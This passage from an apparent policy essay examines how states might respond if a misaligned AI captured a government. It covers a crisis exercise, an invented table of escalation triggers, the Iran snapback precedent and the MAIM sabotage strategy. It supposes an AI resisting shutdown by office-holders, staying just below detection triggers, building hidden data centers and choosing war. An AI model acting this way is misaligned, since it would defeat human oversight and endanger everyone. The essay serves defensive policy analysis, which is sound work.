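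The participants recognized that they could not mobilize against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. They looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They also wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis.

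When they could not rule out further attacks, they leaned toward more aggressive and preventive action, even if it would be disruptive. Once they knew an AI was responsible, they wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also felt they needed to understand the AI's motives before they could communicate with it.

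A two-hour exercise cannot predict what a real government would do, and this one gave participants an answer that real officials might wait months to get. The AI agents in the exercise also belonged to no state. If an AI had captured the attacking state, officials would be wrong to treat the state and the AI as alternative suspects. If they asked the state's government to help contain an uncontrolled AI, they might be asking that same AI for help.

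### Acting before certainty

Since waiting for proof could use up most of T, governments might agree in advance to take limited steps on weaker evidence. Even a low probability that the suspicion is right is enough to justify steps that would do little harm if it is wrong. The agreement below is an invented example.

| Trigger | Agreed step | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| One strong sign | Share the evidence and check domestic copies of the suspected AI system | Until analysts explain the sign |
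| Two strong and independent signs | Cut nonessential network links and pause shipments of advanced chips | 30 days, unless members renew it |
| Reliable reports that office-holders tried to shut the AI down and failed | Stop all trade in AI equipment, shelter officials who flee and put defensive forces on alert | 90 days, unless members renew it |

The time limits would reduce the harm from a false alarm, because the measures would lapse without anyone having to admit a mistake. The triggers would also keep governments from having to start their argument from scratch during a crisis.

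The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously breaking the deal, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no ally of Iran could block the sanctions with a veto. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month over Russian and Chinese objections.

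But inspectors had spent years measuring Iran's uranium. Evidence of AI control would be much more open to dispute, and an ally that the captured state had bought off could keep disputing whether two signs were independent. If the AI learned what the triggers were, it could also stay just below them.

Even easily reversed measures may have permanent effects. In the summer of 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, partly to restrain its expansion in Asia. Washington could have lifted the embargo in a day, but Japan's leaders saw their reserves shrinking and decided to fight while they still had fuel. An AI running short of chips might make a similar decision, and so might a frightened human government that had done nothing wrong.

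Governments would do well to begin with steps that mainly protect themselves. A country could remove the suspected system from its own ministries, keep paper copies of essential records, and practice running its power grid by hand. These steps would not require its allies' consent or threaten anyone, and they would make the AI's later threats less effective. But they would not stop the AI from gaining strength in the rival state.

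### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

A more forceful proposal would make it unnecessary to find out whether a rival's government or its AI was in control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will not let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Other states would have reason to sabotage the project whether the rival lost control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or kept control, which could let it dominate everyone else.

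They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that expected its rivals to disable a dangerous project would have less reason to start one. Their example of an escalation ladder begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, and then open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them. Physical attacks come next, though they think these are probably unnecessary, and the last rung is a broader conflict.

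Hendrycks and colleagues believe the standoff already exists by default but that states must maintain it. They want states to make the steps of escalation clear to one another, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war, and to build data centers far from cities. They also want inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site followed the rules, without revealing its secrets.

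This policy could save a lot of time if governments applied it early. They would only have to establish whether a state was building a system too dangerous for anyone to have, not whether an AI had already captured the state. They could sabotage the state's training runs while humans were still in charge there, which might prevent the capture.

Sabotage would be less effective after an AI had taken control, because the state would already have a capable AI. It might stop that AI from training a stronger successor in a large data center, which would lengthen T, but it probably would not remove the AI from power, because copies could keep running at small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers only when they are large, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues say this of undeclared data centers in general.

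Deterrence also depends on how the other side weighs its risks. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM, like nuclear deterrence, requires rational actors. A misaligned AI might be rational and still hard to deter. If it expected its rivals to disable it eventually, it might prefer a 20% chance of winning a war now to near-certain defeat later.

States would also have trouble agreeing on what counted as a dangerous project. A company training a better medical model and a ministry training a military planner might use the same chips in the same building. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues see these failures as useful cover for sabotage, but a government could also blame a rival for a fault in its own cooling system and retaliate for an attack that never happened.

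The threat of sabotage could drive AI projects into hiding, too. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that such a project could cost several hundred billion dollars. They expect this to discourage most states. But an AI with control of a national budget might accept the delay and expense, and its engineers could truthfully tell the president that foreigners were planning to attack the sites above ground.

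A captured state could even use the policy against its opponents. It could accuse a neighbor of building a dangerous system, sabotage the neighbor's data centers and call this self-defense. Other governments would find it awkward to object if they had accepted that any state may disable a project it fears. The neighbor would also lose computers it needed to find out what was happening in the captured state.
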